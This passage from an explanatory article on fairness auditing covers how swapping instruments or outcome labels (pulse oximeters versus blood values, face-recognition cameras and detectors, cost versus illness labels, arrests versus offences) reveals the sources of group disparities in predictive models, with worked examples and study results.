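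In their example, the outcome simply equals the true value. The true value averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other, which is half the size. The noise has a variance of 1, and the true values across both groups have a variance of 8/3. The fitted slope is therefore 8/11 instead of 1, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average of 2.

| | True average | Average prediction | Average squared error |
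|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Smaller group | 4 | 3.45 | 0.90 |

If the scale measured how ill people were, the model would understate illness in the smaller, sicker group and overstate it in the larger one. This is regression to the mean again, which could make a fair oximeter look unfair in hospital records but here produces a real error in the model's output. The gap in average error equals the share of the slope lost to noise (3/11) times the difference between the group averages (3). The gap in squared error also depends on the groups' sizes and on how widely true values vary within each group.

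Adding group membership to the inputs removes the gap in average error, but people with the same true value then get different predictions on average, depending on their group. In the example, the model relies on group membership because the measurement is poor. The slope falls to 0.4, and the model adds 1.8 to the prediction for anyone in the smaller group. For people with a true value of 2.5, the average prediction is 3.4 in the smaller group and 1.6 in the larger one.

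Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, where their assumptions hold only loosely. When the model predicted crime rates for 1,994 American communities, grouped by race, more noise widened the gap in squared error between the groups. Among law students, 86% of whom were white, noise widened the racial gap only when the model was not given the students' race. It did not widen the gap between male and female law students, whose average features were similar.

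More data would not help, because the result assumes an unlimited supply. Khani and Liang suggest repeating the measurements to estimate the noise and correct for it. Averaging four independent readings would cut noise of 3 points to 1.5, and the model would keep 88% of the slope instead of 64%. Among the veterans, however, a patient with a large oximeter error often had another large error later that day, so averaging four readings of the same finger would probably reduce the noise by less.

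An auditor who checked only whether the oximeter was equally accurate in both groups would miss this kind of disparity. A swap experiment would detect it, because replacing the oximeter readings with blood values would reduce the noise for everyone and shrink the gap.

### Retraining or keeping the trained model

"Holding the model fixed" can mean keeping the trained model and changing only its inputs, or keeping the training procedure and training a separate model on each kind of reading. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the oximeter reads 3 points high for everyone, and patients whose true blood oxygen is below 90% need an alarm. A model trained on blood values and then given oximeter readings misses everyone between 87% and 90%, while one trained on oximeter readings learns to raise the alarm when the reading is below 93% and misses none of them.

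If a loss found with the fixed model disappears after retraining, the model could learn to correct the measurement error. If the loss persists, either the readings have lost information or the error depends on a characteristic that can't be inferred from the model's inputs. For a warning model originally trained on oximeter readings, the retrained comparison is closer to what the hospital wants to know.

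Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, kept the trained diagnostic models fixed and changed the images. They degraded chest X-rays and brain scans to imitate a lower radiation dose or a faster scan, repaired them with three kinds of AI software, and gave the results to the models, which had been trained on the original images. As the degradation increased, a standard measure of pixel accuracy fell by 26% for the brain scans and 9% for the X-rays, but the diagnostic models' performance changed little. The score for outlining brain tumours varied by no more than about 3%, and the average AUC for twelve chest findings by 1%.

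Disparities changed somewhat more. At a medium noise level, Wohlrapp and colleagues compared groups on 36 combinations of a chest finding and a type of repair software. The gap between the sexes widened significantly in eight and never narrowed significantly. The gap between age groups changed significantly in twelve, narrowing in eight of them. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests. No change for race was significant, which the researchers attributed to large error bars, but some changes were significant when the smallest racial groups were left out. Some changes reached about 5 percentage points of sensitivity or specificity, but most were small compared with the disparities the models already had. The visible quality of the images was a poor predictor of the harm.

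### Blood values in place of oximeter readings

*Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) applied the retrained version of the swap to the pulse oximeter. The data came from *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024), which pairs oximeter and blood readings from three databases of American intensive care patients. In each pair, staff recorded the oximeter reading no more than five minutes before the blood reading, and both values are between 70% and 100%. The public version has 49,099 pairs, one per hospital admission, but Martins and colleagues used every eligible pair from each admission, for a total of 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients.

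They trained two copies of each model, one that received the arterial blood value (SaO2) and one that received the oximeter reading (SpO2). Both copies had the same settings and the same split between training and test cases. Their other inputs were also the same, and included age, sex, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and organ failure scores, but not race. They tried logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and reported XGBoost in detail because it generally did better.

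The models predicted death in hospital and two outcomes based on the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs. The two SOFA outcomes were whether the patient would have at least one point for the lungs in the next 24 hours, and whether the total would rise by at least two. The roughly 18% of patients who died accounted for 24.0% of the pairs because they tended to have more blood tests. The results therefore give extra weight to the sickest patients.

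The models with blood values generally did slightly better, though the AUC often differed only marginally. The main result is for pairs in which the oximeter read at least 3 points above the blood value. Among these, recall for death was 0.63 with blood values and 0.59 with oximeter readings, a highly significant difference. For every 100 such pairs that preceded a death, the oximeter model missed four more than the model with blood values.

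That result is real, but it partly follows from how the pairs were selected. In these pairs, the oximeter model receives a higher oxygen reading than the blood model does, so it will raise fewer alarms if it treats low oxygen as a warning sign at all. This would happen even if the errors were random and equally common in every group. The pattern also reversed in pairs where the oximeter read too low, with the oximeter model having higher recall and the blood model higher accuracy. The two models differed largely in whether they missed more deaths or raised more false alarms.

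Martins and colleagues defined hidden hypoxemia as an arterial saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 88% or more, whereas the Michigan and veterans' studies set the limit for the reading at 92%. In these patients, the blood model again had higher recall but lower accuracy. A hospital may well prefer that balance for a dangerous condition, but it could also get more alarms from the oximeter model by lowering that model's threshold. A fairer comparison would set both models to raise the same number of alarms and count the deaths each missed.

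### The missing effect in Black patients

If the oximeter's error caused a racial disparity in these models, Black patients should have gained most from the swap, because hidden hypoxemia affected 3.8% of them, compared with 2.8% of White patients. Yet Martins and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models in Black patients. People cite this result less often than the fall in recall, but it is more direct evidence of whether the instrument caused a disparity.

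Given the other figures, one would expect a small effect. Suppose large overestimates occur in 30% of the pairs before a death in Black patients and 20% in White patients. If recall falls by 4 points in those pairs and stays the same elsewhere, overall recall falls by 1.2 points in Black patients and 0.8 in White patients. The swap would change the gap by only 0.4 points. Pairs in which the oximeter reads low would offset some of the loss in both groups.

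A true fall of 1.2 points in recall for Black patients would usually go undetected in these data. There were 3,397 Black patients, compared with 25,979 White patients, and 589 of the Black patients died in hospital. If the two models disagreed about 10% of those deaths, the change in recall would have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, counting each patient once.

For their significance tests, Martins and colleagues split the data into ten parts, tested the models on each part after training them on the other nine, and compared the ten pairs of results. Any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their data, so the ten differences are not independent and the test can overstate the evidence. The tests also compare the models within a group, whereas a disparity is a difference between groups. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another would not show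 that the swap affected the groups differently.

The same caution applies to the 605 Asian patients, who did show a significant difference. The model's F1 score for them, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.55 with blood values to 0.51 with oximeter readings. The trend was similar for other outcomes and measures, so the difference may be real. But five groups, three outcomes and four measures make 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance.

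Other inputs may also have compensated for the oximeter's errors. The lung part of the SOFA score normally depends on the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, which skin colour does not affect. Both models received recent SOFA scores, so even the oximeter model received some indirect information about the patient's blood oxygen. On an ordinary ward, where staff seldom take arterial samples, a model has less information to compensate for oximeter errors, so the same error could cause more harm.

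Inputs that reveal race can also help a model by letting it adjust for an offset that it was not explicitly given. *Quantifying Racial Bias in SpO2 Measurements Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Karli, Hilborn and Unluturk, 2025) trained models on BOLD to distinguish Black patients from White patients, after reducing the number of White patients to 5,000 to roughly match the 4,556 Black patients.

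| Inputs to the model | Accuracy in predicting race |
|---|---|
| All | 72.6% |
| All except SpO2 | 70.1% |
| All except SpO2 and SaO2 | 69.3% |
| SpO2 minus SaO2 in place of both | 72.9% |

The difference between the two readings is as useful as the readings themselves, so the oximeter's error carries some information about race. But the model gets most of its accuracy from other inputs. Creatinine (a blood test of kidney function), region and age all ranked above SpO2 in importance, and the models in the swap experiment used two of those three.

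Using race as a stand-in for pigment would also have made any effect of skin tone look smaller, but BOLD has no measurement of skin tone. Its records don't separate race from ethnicity either, because the hospitals recorded "Hispanic or Latino" as an alternative to Black or White. An auditor could compare patients by skin tone directly with pigment measurements like those of Martin and colleagues, whose estimates of the typology angle had a typical standard error of 3°.

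The experiment shows that an oximeter error can change the model's decision about an individual patient, but not that the oximeter causes a racial disparity in these models. The results do not rule out a modest disparity from this source.

### One matcher, eleven cameras

Face recognition offers a cleaner comparison, because the same person can stand in front of many cameras. In a typical system, a camera unit takes a picture and a program called a matcher scores how similar that picture is to a stored one. If genuine users from one group get lower scores, the picture or the matcher could be responsible.

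Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, compared cameras while holding the matcher fixed. In a 2018 test organised by the US Department of Homeland Security, eleven commercial camera systems photographed a diverse group of 363 volunteers in a controlled setting. One leading commercial matcher scored all the pictures against stored pictures of the same people. The researchers related these scores to an estimate of how much light each face reflected, and to gender, age, height, eyewear and race.

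People with darker skin got lower scores and took longer to photograph. Skin reflectance had the strongest net effect of all the characteristics and predicted the scores better than race did. Its effect on the scores also varied between camera systems, unlike the effects of the other characteristics. It was weaker in systems that were more accurate overall, and almost negligible in the most accurate one. Since the matcher never changed, it alone cannot explain this variation. A buyer who tested only one camera might have blamed the matcher for a disparity that another camera would have nearly removed.

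A system rejects a genuine user only if the score falls below its threshold, so the eleven cameras could have had different skin-tone effects on scores but equally few rejections. The scores are still useful for tracing a cause because they reveal differences too small to produce many errors among 363 people.

In their slides, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extend the work to 148 combinations of camera and matcher, tested on 422 people in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, they looked for the set of characteristics that best predicted the scores. Face lightness appeared in 61% of the final models and race in only 6%, always alongside lightness. We would expect this pattern if the cause lies in how the camera records light.

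The slides also describe the effect of changing the stored pictures. When the matchers compared new pictures with stored ones from earlier days, men scored higher than women in 46% of the combinations. With high-quality stored pictures from the same day, gender affected scores in less than half as many. The cameras and matchers were the same, so the age or quality of the stored pictures must have contributed to the gap. Sirotin and Vemury suspect that women's appearance varies more from day to day than men's.

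Researchers can study brightness without new cameras by choosing among existing photographs. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) compared the scores of Caucasian and African-American women. It narrowed the gap by about 30% to 58% by restricting the comparison to pairs of pictures with nearly equal facial brightness, excluding pictures that seemed overexposed, or matching the brightness patterns of the two groups. A good part of the gap remained. This is weaker evidence than swapping cameras would give, because well-lit pictures may differ from the rest in other ways, such as pose or focus.

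### When the camera and the software are both to blame

Later work shows that changing only one part can be misleading. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues tested two photo kiosks intended for travellers on the same 624 volunteers. System A failed to get an acceptable picture of 0.32% of them, and System B failed for 7.05%. For System B, the predicted failure rate rose from 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% for the darkest, with other characteristics held constant.

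These results suggest a bad camera, but the cause could also be the face detector, the program in each kiosk that finds the face in the picture. System B used an old detector from OpenCV, a free software library, so the researchers ran one of the same kind on the pictures from System A. They also tried two other free detectors and repeated the test on enrolment photographs, which staff had taken against a grey background after asking people to remove glasses and head coverings.

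| Pictures | Old OpenCV detector | Dlib detector | Neural network detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photographs | 0.32% missed | 0% | 0% |
| System A | 8.36% missed | 4.02% | 0% |

The old detector reproduced System B's disparity when it was given System A's pictures. Its predicted failure rate was 0.28% for the lightest skin and 24.34% for the darkest. A newer detector found every face in the same pictures, so they contained enough information for detection. The old detector is therefore the most likely source of the disparity.

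Yet the detector also worked for nearly everyone when the photographs were good. An auditor who kept the old detector and replaced System A's pictures with enrolment photographs would attribute almost the whole disparity to image capture. One who kept the pictures and replaced the detector would attribute all of it to the software. Both would be right, because the failures occur only when a weak detector is given a difficult picture. Replacing one part measures its effect in combination with the parts held fixed, so auditors should vary both parts if they can. Even then, they can't decide which part to replace from the table alone, because the decision depends on cost and on whether the new part would work elsewhere.

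Different errors in the same system can also have different sources. *FRTE Demographics*, a page on face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards institute, notes that failures to match two pictures of the same person depend strongly on image quality, such as when pictures of dark-skinned people are underexposed. False matches between different people vary by group even when the pictures are good, possibly because the matcher's training data contained too few people from some groups. Better cameras might therefore narrow the gap in missed matches but barely change the gap in false matches.

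### What a swap needs and what it cannot show

This approach mainly requires a second, better measurement of the same people at nearly the same time. Martins and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, since many devices have no such counterpart in the records. Where one exists, it may cover only some patients. Staff take arterial samples mostly from the very ill, so a swap in intensive care may be weak evidence about a model for ordinary wards. Coverage was also a problem in the kiosk study. System B had failed to capture many of the people with dark skin, so the researchers could not use its pictures to compare detectors fairly.

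The better measurement must also be about equally good in every group. If a hospital mislabels venous blood as arterial more often in one group, the blood readings will have their own disparity. In BOLD, the blood value is also up to five minutes newer than the oximeter reading, which could give the model that uses blood values a small advantage even if both instruments were perfect.

Training and test cases should come from different people, which is hard to ensure with BOLD. Matos and colleagues warn that two of its three databases cover the same Boston hospital from 2008 to 2012 and may contain some patients twice, under identifiers that nobody can link. A model might then be tested on a patient whose data was used to train it. This would inflate recall for both versions of a model, so it is a bigger problem for their absolute recall than for the difference between them.

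A swap also requires many adverse outcomes in the smaller group. If the two versions disagree about 10% of true cases, an auditor needs about 870 true cases from that group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in recall. Few hospitals have that many with paired readings. They could instead add artificial errors to good readings, copying the offset and noise that a study like EXAKT measured, and see how the model responds. This avoids the need for paired readings in every patient, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the artificial errors match real ones.

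Even a perfect swap tests only one device in one model. BOLD's records span 2001 to 2019 and come from many hospitals, so the result of Martins and colleagues averages over whatever oximeters those hospitals used. The swap also leaves the labels unchanged, so it cannot reveal errors in them.

Swapping the instrument in past records also cannot undo the treatment that patients received, which may have depended on the oximeter and affected the outcome that the model predicts. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025) tried to isolate part of this effect, from race through the oximeter's error to the decision to ventilate a patient. Contrary to earlier work, they found that racial differences in the error had minimal impact on ventilation rates. This is a reason not to assume a large effect, but ventilation is a drastic step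 that doctors base on much more than an oximeter, and a decision to give extra oxygen may depend far more on the reading.

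## Changing the label while holding the inputs fixed

Blood values can show how an oximeter affects a warning model, but not whether transfers and deaths were the right outcomes to train the model on. To test the label, an auditor keeps the inputs fixed and uses another record of what happened to the same patients. As in the oximeter swap, the auditor can either compare the trained model's existing scores with the new record or train a second model on that record and see which patients it ranks differently.

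### Equal costs, unequal illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the following year. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

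| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, median score | \$5,147 | \$4,995 |
| Cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | \$35,541 | \$34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia, so this difference does not depend on the method of counting conditions. An auditor who had only the cost data would find little wrong, because the score's calibration to cost was nearly the same in both groups.

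This is because the hospital's Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, though more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination in patients' dealings with doctors.

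Predicting cost more accurately can't fix this disparity. Suppose each condition costs \$3,000 a year in group $a$ and \$2,400 in group $b$. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, \$12,000, to a patient with four conditions in group $a$ and a patient with five in group $b$. Patients in group $b$ must therefore be sicker to be offered help, even though the model has no learning error.

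### Retraining on illness

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same patients and inputs, again without race. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. Among patients held back for testing, Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores from the total-cost model and 26.7% from the chronic-conditions model. Since the researchers changed only the label, neither a shortage of Black patients in the sample nor a fault in the inputs can explain the difference.

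The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A health system that mainly wants to save money might regard that as a loss. The right label therefore depends on the programme's aim and can't be determined from the data alone.

In the same work, the researchers also calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This method uses each patient's actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no hospital has in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

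Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### What a second label can reveal

Suppose the auditor at the invented hospital takes 1,000 patients from each group to whom the warning model gave the same score. In both groups, doctors moved 200 of them to intensive care, so the model looks fair. The auditor then finds a blood test, routinely given to every patient, that signals organ trouble. In both groups, the result is abnormal for 60% of the patients who are deteriorating and 10% of those who aren't.

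| Out of 1,000 patients with the same score | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care (recorded label) | 200 | 200 |
| Abnormal blood test (second label) | 225 | 300 |
| Really deteriorated (unknown to the auditor) | 250 | 400 |

The numbers fit if doctors transfer 80% of deteriorating patients in group $a$ and only 50% in group $b$. The blood test reveals the disparity, but makes it look half as large as it is. If $h$ is the share of true cases that the second label catches and $w$ is the share of other patients it wrongly marks, then at any given score

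$$\text{gap in the second label} = (h-w)\times\text{gap in the construct}.$$

Here that is 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 percentage points. A noisier test would shrink the gap further, and a test that came out abnormal equally often in sick and healthy patients would hide it completely.

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out which conclusions hold in general. Their test of fairness, called sufficiency, asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. For a proxy that is a consequence of the construct, as a transfer is of a deterioration, they call the proxy unbiased if

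$$L \perp A \mid Y,$$

meaning that group membership makes no difference to the label once the true state is known. For a proxy that is a cause of the construct, the condition is $Y \perp A \mid L$. In both cases they also assume that the model's inputs affect the later of the two variables only through the earlier one.

| Second label | Conclusion that follows | Conclusion that needs more assumptions |
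|---|---|---|
| Unbiased consequence of the construct | Unequal on the label, so unequal on the construct | Equal on the label, so equal on the construct |
| Unbiased cause of the construct | Equal on the label, so equal on the construct | Unequal on the label, so unequal on the construct |
| Biased, in either position | None in general | Equal on the label, so unequal on the construct |

Deterioration causes abnormal blood tests, so the auditor can treat the 7.5-point gap as evidence of a real disparity, provided the test is unbiased. If the test had shown no gap, the auditor would have needed to know that it was informative enough to reveal one. With more than two levels of illness, differences can cancel out. Group $b$ might have more very sick patients and fewer moderately sick ones, but the same number of abnormal tests.

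Mhasawade and colleagues also show that trying to make a model fair on the wrong label can make a disparity worse. They trained a model to predict cost, without using race, on a synthetic version of the care-management data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. At the 55th percentile, White patients went on to cost more than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Judged by cost alone, the scores might seem to favour Black patients. Adding race to the inputs made costs equal at that threshold but widened the gap in illness, because the model could now lower Black patients' scores to match their lower spending.

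### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

In one label swap, the inputs are knee X-rays. Black patients with worn knee joints report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example stress. Or the standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, might miss damage that causes pain. Its developers worked decades ago with white British populations.

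To separate these explanations, researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain patients reported. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people in an American study of knee arthritis and tested it on 1,295 others. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equally severe X-rays, first according to the radiologists and then according to the network.

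| Severity measure held equal | Racial gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares, 3–16% and 33–56%, are far apart. The X-rays contained information about Black patients' pain that the grades left out, so a model trained to reproduce the grades would have been unlikely to learn to use it.

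The table compares a network with human readers, so the label is not the only thing that changes. As a check on their methods, the researchers also trained a network of the same design on the grades, and it reproduced them closely (an $R^2$ of 0.87). That network would presumably have missed most of what the grades miss, but the researchers did not report how much of the racial gap it accounted for. The training sample also mattered. When trained on a sample with no Black patients, the pain-trained network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large mixed samples. Comparing the effects of label quality and sample balance requires experiments designed for that purpose.

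Reported pain could itself be a biased label. If stress makes one group's pain worse, a network that recognises race in an X-ray could predict more pain for that group without finding anything wrong in the knee. The researchers' checks make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial, income and education group, and its score remained a strong predictor after they adjusted for all three characteristics. It also accounted for more of the gap than the grades did (31% against 7%) at study sites it had not trained on.

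Still, more than half of the gap remained, and the researchers could not identify the features that the network used. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. That is enough to study a difference between groups, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one knee. Even so, if eligibility for knee replacement required severe pain and a severe network score instead of a severe grade, 22% of Black patients' knees would qualify rather than 11%. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide.

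### When a useful input does harm

Developers usually give a model every input that improves its predictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make decisions worse when the label is biased.

The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose police catch half of all offences in a heavily patrolled district and a quarter in a lightly patrolled one. If one person from each district has four past arrests, the person from the heavily patrolled district has probably committed 8 offences and the other 16. Suppose also that the average in both districts is 12 offences, and that each person's future offending lies halfway between their own past number and that average.

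| | Past arrests | Past offences | Future offences | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily patrolled district | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Lightly patrolled district | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3.5 |

The district helps to predict arrests, but a model that uses it will rank the first person as riskier, although the second will commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score, which is less wrong.

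Let $f_X$ be the best prediction of the label from the inputs $X$, and $f_{XW}$ the best prediction when the model also has the input $W$. The theorem in the paper amounts to

$$E[(f_{XW}-Y)^2]-E[(f_X-Y)^2]=E[(f_{XW}-f_X)^2]-2\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(f_{XW},Y\mid X)].$$

The first term on the right measures how far the extra input moves the predictions, so it is never negative. If the covariance is zero or negative, meaning that among people with the same $X$ the new predictions do not rise with the construct, the extra input can only increase the error. A single input that enters the model linearly is therefore better left out if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the construct have opposite signs. When the label differs from the construct only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds.

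Nobody can compute the correlation with the construct from the records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county but no record of undetected crime, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the location was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worse when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can't determine from the arrest data alone which of these cases applies to the county.

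The care-management data included a second label, whether a patient had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which omitted past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients with that many chronic conditions and more Black patients. If removing an input makes a model worse on the recorded label but better on a credible second label, an auditor can treat the recorded label as a likely source of the disparity.

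In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used this idea to choose a model's inputs. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions staff's scores as correct, and then distorted those scores by adding an artificial advantage for men. Models trained on embeddings (long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text) predicted the distorted scores well, partly because the embeddings revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly. Models restricted to 396 qualities that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, predicted the distorted scores less well but the original ones better. The restriction doesn't remove every effect of a biased label, since the model may still give too little weight to a relevant quality that is more common among women.

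Their results also expose a weakness in a popular test for bias, which changes the signs of gender in an application and checks whether the score changes. With the original, undistorted labels, the embedding model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower on average, on a scale from 4 to 20. A developer who blamed the labels would have been wrong. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed qualities that mattered for admission and were related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. The test can also miss biased labels. By their formula, labels that raised every man's score and lowered every woman's by about 0.37 points would cancel the effect.

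### Searching for wrong labels without right ones

Confident learning finds label errors when there is no second label, by training a model on the existing labels and looking for cases where it confidently predicts a different one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to segmentation, the task of outlining an object in an image pixel by pixel.

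They split the images into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model is used to check labels it was trained on. For each class, such as "face" or "background", they calculate the model's average confidence in that class among the pixels labelled with it. A pixel's label is a suspected error if the model favors the other class and its confidence is at least the average for that class. For example, if the average for "face" is 0.9, a pixel labelled "background" that the model gives a 0.95 chance of being face is a suspected error. Finally, they compare how common these errors are in each group, and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small.

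To test the method, Parikh and colleagues left the outlines of men's faces alone and shrank some of the women's. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the outlines, and to 15.0% when they shrank half. For men it stayed at about 3%. The method also detected that the women's outlines were too small.

Ordinary accuracy measures were misleading on the same images. They score how well the model's outlines overlap the given ones, and the gap in that score between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points as the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The model was learning to draw women's faces too small, which improved its overlap with the faulty outlines.

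This also limits confident learning. When the researchers shrank all the women's outlines, the signal weakened instead of growing stronger, because the model had no correct examples of women's faces to contradict the wrong ones. The method detects inconsistent labels. At the invented hospital, it might detect a problem if some doctors transferred group $b$'s patients promptly and others did not. If every doctor used the same higher threshold for that group, and the inputs revealed group membership, the model would learn that threshold and its predictions would match the labels.

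Disagreement can also have an innocent cause. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, the rate of suspected errors was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before anyone altered a label. The annotators may have outlined lesions less carefully on darker skin, or the lesions' edges may have been harder to see. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot separate these causes without verified outlines.

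### If the second label is biased too

A critic could accept every number in the blood-test example and still reject the hospital auditor's conclusion. Doctors may treat both groups alike, and the blood test may give more false alarms in group $b$.

| Account of group $b$ | Really deteriorated | Moved to intensive care | Abnormal blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors transfer too few patients | 400 | 50% of 400 = 200 | 60% of 400 + 10% of 600 = 300 |
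| Blood test gives more false alarms | 250 | 80% of 250 = 200 | 60% of 250 + 20% of 750 = 300 |

Looking at the two labels together does not show which account is right. If the labels' errors are unrelated, then under both accounts 120 patients will have a transfer and an abnormal test, 80 only a transfer, 180 only an abnormal test, and 620 neither. The objection is sound, because disagreement between two labels shows that they can't both be unbiased, but not which one is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues likewise need at least one unbiased proxy, and leave open whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without one.

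More labels can help if they supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two yes-or-no labels sort a group's patients into four categories, which supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: how common the condition is and, for each label, the share of true cases it catches and the share of other patients it wrongly marks. Three labels supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is generally enough if each label is informative and their errors are unrelated among patients in the same true state. An auditor with only two labels can combine data from both groups, but this works only if each label's error rates are the same in both, which rules out the bias the auditor is looking for. The assumption of unrelated errors is also hard to meet, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may lack a diagnosis, a specialist's bill and a blood test for that same reason.

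When the data are not enough, an auditor can add outside knowledge to the analysis as assumptions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) treats the construct as an unobserved quantity and models how it produces the label. In the paper's diabetes example, a survey records whether someone has a diagnosis. The model assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis and that people without health insurance have to be sicker before they are diagnosed. The size of that difference comes from public health research.

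The estimate of the true diabetes rate depends on that outside figure. Suppose 6% of uninsured people have a diagnosis. If doctors have diagnosed 60% of uninsured diabetics, the true rate is 10%, but if they have diagnosed 75%, it is 8%. The survey is consistent with both rates. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore recommend varying such figures to see how much the predictions change. If the conclusion about a disparity holds for every plausible value, the auditor doesn't need to know the exact one.

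Measuring the same proxy twice is a poor substitute for outside knowledge. Mikhaeil and colleagues also model arrests in two periods. If $\alpha$ is the direct effect of policing on arrests, $\beta$ is the difference in behaviour between heavily and lightly policed areas, and $\gamma$ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, then we can estimate only the combined difference, $\alpha+\gamma\beta$, from the records. A total of 0.5 could mean that policing accounts for the whole difference ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$) or that behaviour accounts for part of it ($\alpha=0.3$, $\gamma=0.4$, $\beta=0.5$). The second period gives the same total, so it doesn't help us choose between these explanations. With good outside information, however, such a model can predict the construct better than one that only drops the problematic input.

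Sometimes knowing the direction of the second label's error is enough. The count of chronic conditions in the care-management study relied on diagnoses, and people who get less care probably get fewer diagnoses. That would make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the measured gap of one condition is more likely to be too small than too large. The blood tests and blood pressure readings show a gap in the same direction without depending on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still had to take them. Together, these measures make a strong case against the cost label, even though no label in the study is perfect.

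Decisions can also distort a label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) points out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs and improve health, so both outcomes partly reflect the programme's effects. On the hospital ward, an alarm may lead to treatment that prevents a transfer, and the records will then count a useful warning as a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on their health measures. A hospital already using its model would have to run similar checks.

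The most direct way to answer the critic is to collect a better label for a small sample, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also recommend when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. Doctors could review the charts of 200 randomly chosen patients from each group, all with the same score, without knowing each patient's group or whether the patient was transferred. If 25% of one group and 40% of the other had really deteriorated, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. That would favour the explanation that doctors transfer too few patients. The reviewers would still depend on the charts, though, so a faulty oximeter could mislead them too if they judge deterioration partly by oxygen readings.

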